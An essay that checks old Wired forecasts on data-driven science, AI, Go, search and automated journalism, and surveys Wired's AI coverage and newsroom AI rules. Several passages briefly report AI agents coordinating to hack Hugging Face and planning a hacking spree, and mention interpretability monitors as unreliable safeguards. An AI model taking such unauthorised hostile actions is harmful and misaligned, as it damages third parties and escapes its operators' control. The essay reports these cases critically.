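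Anderson's examples have the same flaw. Google's ranking relied on a theory that people's links are votes of confidence and that votes from popular pages should count for more. Once spammers learned to manufacture links, Google's engineers had to think hard about why people make them. *The End of Theory* (Pereira, 2008), a blog post by a machine-learning researcher, noted that the biological methods Anderson admired all depend on statistical models of the genome and of how species are related, and that without such constraints the patterns would be "mere coincidences". *hypothesizing about hypotheses* (2008) replied that biologists also went beyond Venter's list, using sequencing data to form new hypotheses and test old ones.

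The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Chris Anderson* (2008), endorsed Pereira's argument and added a counterexample from particle physics. The field already worked with petabytes of data and seemed to need theory more as its data grew. *What Good is a Theory?* (Carroll, 2008) gives figures that help explain why. The Large Hadron Collider, then about to open near Geneva, would produce about 10 petabytes of data a second but store only about 15 petabytes a year. Physicists could therefore keep only about a second and a half's worth of data a year, and needed a theory to decide which collisions might be interesting.

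Another objection is that a correlation can be good enough for making predictions but not for giving advice. Princeton's CITP, in *The End of Theory?* (2008), imagined a finding that people who eat spinach have strong muscles, which would help in guessing who is strong. Spinach might cause the strength, or people in poor health might dislike spinach. It might even be bad for them, in which case telling everyone to eat more would do harm. A similar problem arose with beta carotene, a nutrient in vegetables. People who ate a lot of it had less lung cancer, but in a large Finnish trial, male smokers who took it as a supplement developed 18 percent more lung cancer than those who did not.

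This is the best argument against the radical claim, and it also shows where Anderson was right. A doctor choosing a treatment has to consider causes, but a company that only wants to predict which page a user will click on can often ignore them, at least until users change their behaviour.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and biologist, argued in EMBO Reports in 2009 that science must explain patterns as well as find them. Carroll, a physicist, made the same point using planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler found rules that described the orbits, and Isaac Newton's theory explained why the rules held. Newton's theory was also better for someone who cares only about prediction, because it covered comets, tides and eventually spacecraft, on which Kepler had no data. *Defining the Scientific method*, a 2009 editorial in Nature Methods, was more lenient. It asked whether lists and correlations without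 models count as science and answered with "a qualified no".

### Patterns that have to be there

Calude and Longo tried to refute Anderson with mathematics, using a theorem that can be checked by hand on a small scale. All 512 possible strings of nine zeros and ones contain three equal digits at evenly spaced positions. The eight-digit string 01100110 avoids this pattern, since its zeros are at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 and its ones at 2, 3, 6 and 7. But adding either digit to the end creates it, because a zero produces zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a one produces ones at 3, 6 and 9.

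Van der Waerden's theorem generalises this to any number of symbols and any length of pattern. Every long enough string contains a pattern of the chosen length, made of the same symbol at evenly spaced positions. Any string of 35 zeros and ones contains four evenly spaced copies of the same digit, and any string of 1,132 contains six. This holds even if the digits come from coin tosses, so finding such a pattern doesn't help predict the next digit.

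A related result, Ramsey's theorem, covers relationships as well as strings. At any party of six, at least three guests all know one another or at least three are all strangers to one another. One guest, Anna, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, and any two of them know each other, those two and Anna all know one another. If no two of them do, the three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works if three of the guests are strangers to her. Calude and Longo use the general theorem to show that any large enough database contains regularities of any chosen size, whatever the data are about.

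They also claim, less convincingly, that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they show that almost all long strings are random in the sense that no program can shorten them much. But this counts every possible string equally, and real databases are not a fair sample of possible strings. Ordinary text, for example, compresses easily because it is full of real regularities. An analyst can also test a pattern on new data, where an accidental one will usually fail. The theorem refutes Anderson's claim that numbers "speak for themselves", but it does not show that careful data mining is hopeless.

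In practice, the bigger danger comes from comparing many variables. Princeton's CITP thought that enough data could rule out chance, which is true of a single pair of variables. But a database with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs. If none were connected, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 25,000 of them as correlated. Measuring more variables therefore increases the risk of finding coincidences, even though collecting more observations of the same variables reduces it.

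### Google Flu Trends

Google ran into this problem within months of Anderson's essay. In November 2008 it launched Flu Trends, which estimated US flu levels from people's Google searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived a week or two late. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. Searches about high-school basketball also fitted well, because its season coincides with flu season, and the engineers had to remove them by hand.

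Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's older figures.

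Lazer and colleagues suspected that news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu, and that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. The engineers had found a correlation without a stable cause. Still, when Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the CDC's figures, the error fell to 0.23, lower than with either alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

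### Proteins, weather and language

Learning from data has since had much larger successes than any Anderson described. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning system from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It does not simulate the physics of a folding chain and gives little insight into how proteins fold, but its designers relied heavily on the theory of evolution. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so AlphaFold compares related proteins from many species to find the parts that changed together. The designers also built facts of geometry into the network and trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that other scientists had worked out, mostly with X-rays and the physics of diffraction.

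Weather forecasting is a harder case for Anderson's critics. Calude and Longo argued that nobody can reliably predict a complicated system by analogy with its past, because it almost never returns to an earlier state. In their example, 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and each second a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The balls will all be back in the first urn after an average of 2^100 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe. Calude and Longo also quoted other researchers who named weather forecasting as a field where observations alone soon fail.

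In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, beat Europe's leading physics-based forecast on roughly 90 percent of the measures DeepMind tested. It had learned how one state of the weather leads to the next, so it could make a forecast without finding a past match for current conditions. Its training data still depended on physics, because meteorologists had used a physical model to fill the gaps between scattered observations.

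Language is the best case for Anderson's argument. Shalizi had joked that anyone who hoped to write a spam filter by data mining, without understanding linguistic structure, deserved the inbox they would get. Language models now filter spam, translate and hold conversations, though their makers built almost no grammar into them. Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books (2025), explains that researchers used to think hard language tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, needed a network with a complicated structure. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was simpler. It relates every word in a sentence directly to every other, and can do so on many chips at once. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) similarly describes the whole period as one in which general methods with ever more resources far outperformed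 specialised ones.

Language models still rely on some theory, but not much. Their builders assume that a word's context reveals a lot about its meaning, and that a network that predicts text well will learn other useful things in the process. Linguists had expected to contribute much more theory than this. But the engineers who build these models use the method Anderson called obsolete. They guess that a change will help, train a small model with it, and measure the result. Anderson's radical claim was wrong, but his modest claim has held up better than most of his critics expected in 2008.

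The radical claim still has followers. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, the ideal of science without theory is now "rampant" in data-driven research, where it hides the assumptions researchers have made. That matters most when the assumptions are bad, as in attempts to detect criminality from photographs of faces.

### Right answers without understanding

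A correct prediction can also mislead the person who makes it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how Newton, in the 1690s, worked out which of three dice outcomes was most probable. His answer was correct, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different questions.

The gap between performance and explanation is far wider for language models. Anthropic has a team that studies their internal workings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team was moving towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be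 the main safeguard. Anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave in a new situation, as Anthropic does, needs the kind of explanation Anderson thought science could drop.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners raised a different worry. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their complaint only partly fits Anderson's argument, because a proof is a chain of reasons rather than a correlation, so AI's results in mathematics are no evidence that science can manage without theory. But a computer can confirm that every step of a proof is valid even if no human understands why the theorem is true.

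### Go, Google and the end of code

Wired's later writers made more definite forecasts about learning from data than Anderson had.

| Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats a Go professional without a handicap (Rémi Coulom, 2014) | In "maybe ten years" | AlphaGo did it in 2015 and beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | Wrong |
| Google's main product is AI, not search (Kelly, 2014) | 2024 | Search still brought in more than half of its parent company's revenue | Wrong |
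| 99 percent of the AI people deal with is narrow and specialised (Kelly, 2014) | 2024 | Specialised systems were everywhere, but so were general chatbots | Partly right |
| Engineers train computers instead of programming them (Jason Tanz, 2016) | "Soon" | Training replaced some code, and trained models now write the rest | Partly right |

Alan Levinovitz's article on the board game Go followed Coulom and his program Crazy Stone to a tournament in Japan. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) dates the article to 12 May 2014. Computers then needed a head start of four stones against a professional. Coulom said he did not like to make predictions, and Levinovitz added that even ten years "may prove too optimistic". Other specialists expected a longer wait. HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* was by someone who had spent most of his adult life on game-playing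 programs and had been telling people to expect a champion-level program in about 2035.

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui 17 months after the article. It then beat Lee, one of the greatest players alive, in four games out of five. A commenter on *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quoted the Wired article, had already asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Someone replied that people had surely tried "lots of buzzwords". The commenter did not expect the approach to match the best programs either, but DeepMind used it in AlphaGo, combined with the search method Coulom had pioneered.

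Levinovitz had also cited Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, as a warning to forecasters because Hsu had given a similar ten-year estimate in 2007. Hsu's date turned out to be good, though he had backed the wrong search method. By 2026 the human player was receiving the handicap instead of the program. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo, given a two-stone advantage, won two of three games against the program KataGo.

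Go also shows how much a complete theory helps. The rules state exactly what every move does, so a program can produce unlimited data by playing against itself. A later version of AlphaGo learned from the rules alone, without human games, whereas epidemiologists have no complete set of rules for flu.

Kelly's October 2014 essay, which History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* quotes at length, attributed the new progress in AI to cheap parallel computing, big data and better algorithms. This explanation was better than Anderson's because it recognized the importance of algorithms, and it still holds. Kelly also recalled asking Google's co-founder Larry Page, around 2002, how a free search engine could make money. Page answered, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Kelly concluded that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than using AI to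 improve search.

He was right about Google's ambition but too early about its business. Search brought in 80 percent of Google's revenue when he wrote, and about 60 percent of its parent Alphabet's in 2022, according to Fortune. In 2024 the share was still about 57 percent. A later version of the forecast, which Quotewise reproduces, gives the date as 2026 and is partly right. In May 2026 Google rebuilt its search box around AI and called this the "biggest upgrade" to it in over 25 years, as Axios reported in *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026), but the product was still called Search.

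Kelly's 99 percent figure is hard to check because he did not say how to count. In 2024, narrow systems still chose people's videos and blocked fraudulent payments, mostly unseen. But he had expected software that could translate any language and "do little else". By that autumn, about 250 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which translated, wrote poems and explained tax forms. His forecast that the business plans of the next 10,000 startups would amount to "Take X and add AI" was more accurate.

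The cover line of the June 2016 issue was "The End of Code". In the article, Tanz explained that engineers now taught software to recognise cats by showing a neural network pictures of cats until it learned, instead of writing rules about whiskers and ears. He expected traditional programming to shrink but not to vanish. In some fields it shrank a great deal. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, said in 2017 that the neural version of the company's translation system took about 500 lines of code, compared with 500,000 for the old one.

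Elsewhere the amount of code grew because trained models learned to write it. By 2026 they were writing most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Unlike neural networks, ordinary programs need little computing power, give the same result every time, and let a programmer find the line that caused a mistake. Tanz had warned that engineers would not be able to look inside a trained network and read how it reached its answers, and the difficulties of Anthropic's interpretability team show that he was right.

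## How Wired has covered AI since ChatGPT

Wired had become a critical magazine years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the summer of 2018, David Karpf read every print issue from its first 25 years. He reported in the anniversary issue that October that the magazine had emphasized optimism over doubt in the 1990s, and that this balance had nearly reversed by 2018.

In *What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog*, Karpf explains that he read the issues in order, took notes, and then traced subjects such as the future of journalism from year to year. He read at a pace he calls "breakneck" and had no fixed scheme for scoring an article's tone, so the 2018 result is one well-informed reader's judgement. In 2022 he began a slower second reading, also counting pages and advertisements.

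Karpf thinks Wired changed mostly in response to the industry. Silicon Valley became "deeply enmeshed in the present-day power structure", and Wired stopped treating its entrepreneurs and investors as heroes. This change came after the 1998 sale to Condé Nast. Karpf compared the staff lists from before and after the founders left and found about 90 percent of the editorial and creative team still in place. The issues of 1998 and 1999 also read much like those of 1995.

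Gideon Lichfield, the editor when ChatGPT came out, was unenthusiastic about the new tools. "I believe a lot of people are overestimating what it can do," he said in Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023). He wanted to "define clear standards that emphasize what quality journalism is about" for the newsroom's own use of AI. Katie Drummond succeeded him later that year and set up a politics desk before the 2024 American election. In early 2025 her reporters broke several stories about the young engineers Elon Musk had brought into federal agencies. Under Drummond, Wired covered the owners of technology companies as political actors.

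### From creative partners to rogue agents

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Wired published an essay in which Kevin Kelly welcomed AI image generators as creative partners for people who could not make such pictures themselves. Most of the magazine's prominent AI stories since then have been about who runs the companies, who pays, or what has gone wrong. Magzter, a digital newsstand, lists the two stories below from the January/February 2026 issue.

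| Date | Story | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Kelly, "Picture Limitless Creativity at Your Fingertips" | Promise: AI makes ordinary people more creative |
| October 2023 | Steven Levy, "What OpenAI Really Wants", with the cover line "Dear AI Overlords, Don't F*ck This Up" | Control: what the company's leaders intend |
| March 2025 | Levy, "If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born" | Promise and danger: whether a company worried about safety can also win a race |
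| October 2025 | Brian Merchant, "AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All" | Money: who loses if the investment fails |
| January/February 2026 | "The Year in Big Shoes: Fidji Simo Takes the Reins" | Control: who runs OpenAI's products |
| January/February 2026 | "The Cure" | Effects on users: people who confide in ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | A report on OpenAI agents that planned a hacking spree on a message board | Failure: what the company did not notice |

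Two 2026 packages, "AI or Die Trying" and "AI Agents Plunged the Tech World Into Chaos", had titles in the same spirit.

The stories are less uniform than their headlines. Levy, who has covered Silicon Valley since the 1980s, had extended access to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He took their ambitions seriously and let their leaders explain them. He also asked OpenAI executives whether someone who doubted that human-level AI was coming could work there comfortably, and most thought not. When Wired asked the "overlords" on a cover not to ruin things, it also credited them with the power to do so.

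### The case for a critical magazine

Karpf's best argument for the change is that the stakes have grown. The investors and entrepreneurs of 2023, he writes, held much the same beliefs as those of 1993 but had "dramatically more money and power". Their mistakes therefore do more damage, and their ideas deserve closer criticism. An overconfident AI company can mislead governments or lose control of a product that hundreds of millions of people use, whereas an essay about the internet in 1995 could mislead some subscribers.

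The early magazine also showed the risks of enthusiasm. In 1994 Wired ran a flattering feature on Global Business Network, Peter Schwartz's consultancy, under a heading that described it as succeeding in shaping the world's future. Wired did not mention in the article that the consultancy had invested in the magazine. Karpf, who credits the historian Fred Turner with spotting this, calls the magazine's early conflicts of interest "staggering in retrospect".

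Some readers think Wired overcorrected. In the discussion under *Is Optimism Wired or Tired?* (2024), one subscriber wished for more of the old optimism but doubted that reality would allow it. Someone replied that the magazine had thrown out the good with the bad, and that its technology and science coverage now "lacks depth and energy".

A more serious charge is that critics of the AI industry underrate its products. Lichfield's remark about overestimation is too vague to score, but his evidence was already going out of date when he gave it. He had asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to study predictive policing (software that predicts where crime will occur), and then asked for sources. It gave him plausible web addresses, but none of them worked. Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab got the same result from ChatGPT, but Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology and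 could search the web, gave her real links when she asked it the same questions.

Karpf made a similar mistake in a review of *Co-Intelligence*, a book by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who urges people to start experimenting with AI. Karpf had a hunch that language models would turn out to be "a substantial-but-incremental advance" on earlier machine learning. The word "incremental" is hard to defend after a year in which AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

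Optimists have underrated AI too. Kelly, Wired's best-known optimist, did so in his 2017 essay on superhuman AI, and Schwartz and Leyden's "The Long Boom" left AI out almost entirely. How much a writer likes a technology doesn't determine how powerful the writer expects it to become. Some of Wired's harshest recent stories are about the danger of highly capable AI, such as agents that can coordinate an attack on another company.

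### Mollick's comparison

In November 2026 Mollick used an AI model to compare Wired's coverage of AI with its coverage of the early internet. Kelly, who had edited much of the early coverage, replied that the result felt about right. His memory of those years is useful evidence, but it can't be used to check how the model reached its answer.

Mollick is friendlier to AI than Karpf, though he does not dismiss its risks. Earlier that month, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reported Mollick's complaint that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from more pressing dangers. That complaint hardly applies to Wired, which writes mostly about those pressing dangers.

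A language model has one clear advantage over a reader like Karpf, which is that it can apply the same questions to thousands of articles without tiring. But the choice of articles matters more than the model. In 1995 Wired was a monthly magazine. Now it also publishes daily news online, and news is usually about something going wrong. A fair comparison would match features with features. It would also remove names and dates, because the model was probably trained on a good deal of writing about Wired's reputation and could repeat it instead of judging the text. People would then need to score some of the same articles to see whether they agree with the model.

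A commenter on Karpf's essay about Wired's first years, who says they were an editor there at the time, objects that the magazine "wasn't optimistic per se". The commenter says the staff were announcing that the internet would be important, without claiming to know where it would lead. A model asked whether an article is positive might score excitement about a big change as approval of it, and so exaggerate the contrast with later coverage.

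Even a careful comparison of Wired's AI coverage with its internet coverage would measure only tone. Judging whether the tone is deserved requires checking the magazine's claims. If Wired is gloomier about AI than it was about the internet, the magazine may have become unfair, or AI may be giving it more to be gloomy about. The internet of the mid-1990s had tens of millions of users and few powerful companies, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three years of its release.

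### Is AI a bubble?

Brian Merchant, who had written a history of the Luddites, made the most consequential of these claims in October 2025. He applied a test that the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch had developed from earlier technology booms. They look for four signs:

- uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology
- "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on it entirely, so that investors can bet on it directly
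- inexperienced investors who can easily buy in
- a story about the future that persuades many people to invest at once

Goldfarb gave AI the maximum score of eight. Merchant compared AI to aviation and radio in the 1920s. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America lost more than 95 percent of their value after 1929, although radio later became a huge business.

The first sign has weakened a good deal since then, because customers have proved willing to pay large amounts for AI. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July.

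It is less clear whether they will pay enough. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after an operating profit in the one before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and had little to do with how the business performed. Its future spending commitments, mostly for computing, are more worrying. They total about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. The payments are spread over time and revenue is still growing quickly, but growth slowed to about 47 percent in that quarter from about 144 percent the quarter before. The commitments make sense only if revenue grows a great deal more.

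Merchant gave no date, and his prediction is still unresolved. A crash would prove him right, and years of profit large enough to cover the spending would prove him wrong. Rising revenue alone cannot settle it, because investors can overpay for a growing company. A crash would not mean that AI does not work, as the history of radio shows.

### The robot reporter

In April 2012, Levy wrote in Wired about Narrative Science, a company whose software turned data into news stories. Its co-founder Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, predicted that computers would write more than 90 percent of news within 15 years. He had also heard someone predict that a computer would win a Pulitzer Prize, the leading award in American journalism, within 20 years, but he thought it would take five.

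Blackman (2012), in *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?*, quotes Levy's description of how the software worked. Engineers gave it good data, such as the play-by-play record of a baseball game, and rules for interpreting the data, such as that the team with more runs wins. Trained journalists, whom the company called "meta-writers", then wrote templates for different angles, like a comeback or a blowout. If one hit raised a team's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, the program could identify that hit as the turning point. Finally, it filled in the sentences from a vocabulary the meta-writers had compiled.

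The rules were easy to adjust. The Big Ten, a college sports conference, asked for stories that praised its players even when they lost, and the engineers changed the settings. For children's baseball, they had the program leave out dropped catches because parents did not want to read about them.

Hammond expected a computer to win a Pulitzer because it could find stories in more data than any person could read. When a Canadian radio host asked whether he had been joking, he said he had not. "If I am wrong, I'm wrong about the timing," he added, according to J-Source, a Canadian journalism site.

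Hammond predicted that a computer would win a Pulitzer by 2017, but none had by 2026. Journalists now win with AI's help, mainly in searching documents. According to The Decoder, the Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked files for its 2026 entry on Chinese surveillance technology, and the Minnesota Star Tribune had ChatGPT translate a killer's coded diary before language experts checked the result. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, doubts that AI should write or edit the entries. Levy's guess in 2012 was better than Hammond's. He suggested that computers might one day act as "legmen to human writers", doing the searching while people wrote.

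Hammond's 90 percent forecast comes due in April 2027, counting from the article's publication, and will almost certainly fail. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a University of Maryland study, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged about 9 percent of them. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that 5.24 percent were AI-generated and 3.98 percent were mixed. The 5.24 percent figure is closest to what Hammond meant, and it would have to grow seventeenfold in under two years to reach 90 percent.

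Broader counts come closer to Hammond's prediction. The marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from the web and found that about half of the new ones were mainly AI-generated. But the share had stayed near that level since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), and many of these pages are not news. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs of AI writing on only one in ten of 10,000 webpages of all kinds. All these figures depend on detection software, which may miss the template-written reports Hammond's company produced.

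| Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a bubble (Merchant, 2025) | No date | Revenue rose sharply, and so did spending commitments | Still open |
| A computer wins a Pulitzer Prize (Hammond, 2012) | 2017 | People won, and some later used AI for research | Wrong |
| Computers write more than 90 percent of news (Hammond, 2012) | 2027 | AI wrote about 5 percent of US newspaper articles in 2025 and part of another 4 percent | Still open, but very unlikely |

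Hammond was right that machines would write readable news in bulk, but a different method achieved it. Salesforce bought Narrative Science in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT showed that a program could write about nearly anything without templates.

### Wired's rules and its own mistake

In early 2023 Wired became one of the first news organisations to publish rules on generative AI. Talking Biz News' *How Wired plans to use, and not use, AI* quotes the main rule, which bans AI-generated text, even a few sentences of background, except in stories meant to show readers what an AI wrote. Staff may use AI to suggest headlines and story ideas, but Lichfield refused to replace stock photographs with AI images because many photographers earn part of their living from stock sales. He told writers that Wired would treat undisclosed AI text as "tantamount to plagiarism".

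Lichfield's reasons were that the tools made errors, showed bias and wrote dull prose. The Maryland researchers' audit supports him on errors, at least for the models of 2025. Articles that Pangram flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it classed as human. In 96.5 percent of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, the authors did not disclose any use of AI.

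In May 2025 Wired published one such article, about couples who married inside video games like Minecraft, under the name Margaux Blanchard. The editors became suspicious when the writer would not give the details needed for ordinary payment. Two AI detectors classified the text as human-written, but further checks showed that the story was made up, and Wired retracted it. The magazine's rules relied on writers to be honest, so catching a dishonest one required ordinary checking. That August, Wired admitted that the article had not gone through proper fact-checking or a final edit by a senior editor.

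Other publishers have chosen looser rules. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in August that the Wall Street Journal now lets opinion writers use AI without telling readers. The Maryland researchers had already found AI writing 6.4 times as often in opinion pieces as in news at the Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

The same month, Wired reported that RuntimeWire, an AI-run competitor that the technologist Ryan Merket had started in May, had beaten it to a story by three hours. The story was about how OpenAI's agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as OpenAI staff had revealed at a security conference in Las Vegas. *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* (Wright, 2026) recounts that RuntimeWire's article went live about six minutes after Merket gave his system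 a link to the presentation. Wright found the article "flat and mechanical", with none of the depth a good reporter might add.

Merket told Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, that he had spotted the disclosure himself and decided that it was news, which was the part of the job that made the story a scoop. The software checked the disclosure against earlier records and wrote the story. This was much like Levy's alternative version of the partnership, in which people find the details and a computer does the writing.

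A few of the roughly 30 such outlets go further. At Redazione Zero, an Italian site, AI agents choose, write and check the stories, and no person approves them before publication. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, accepts responsibility for everything that appears. He has banned the site from covering crime and the courts, where a mistake could seriously harm a named person.
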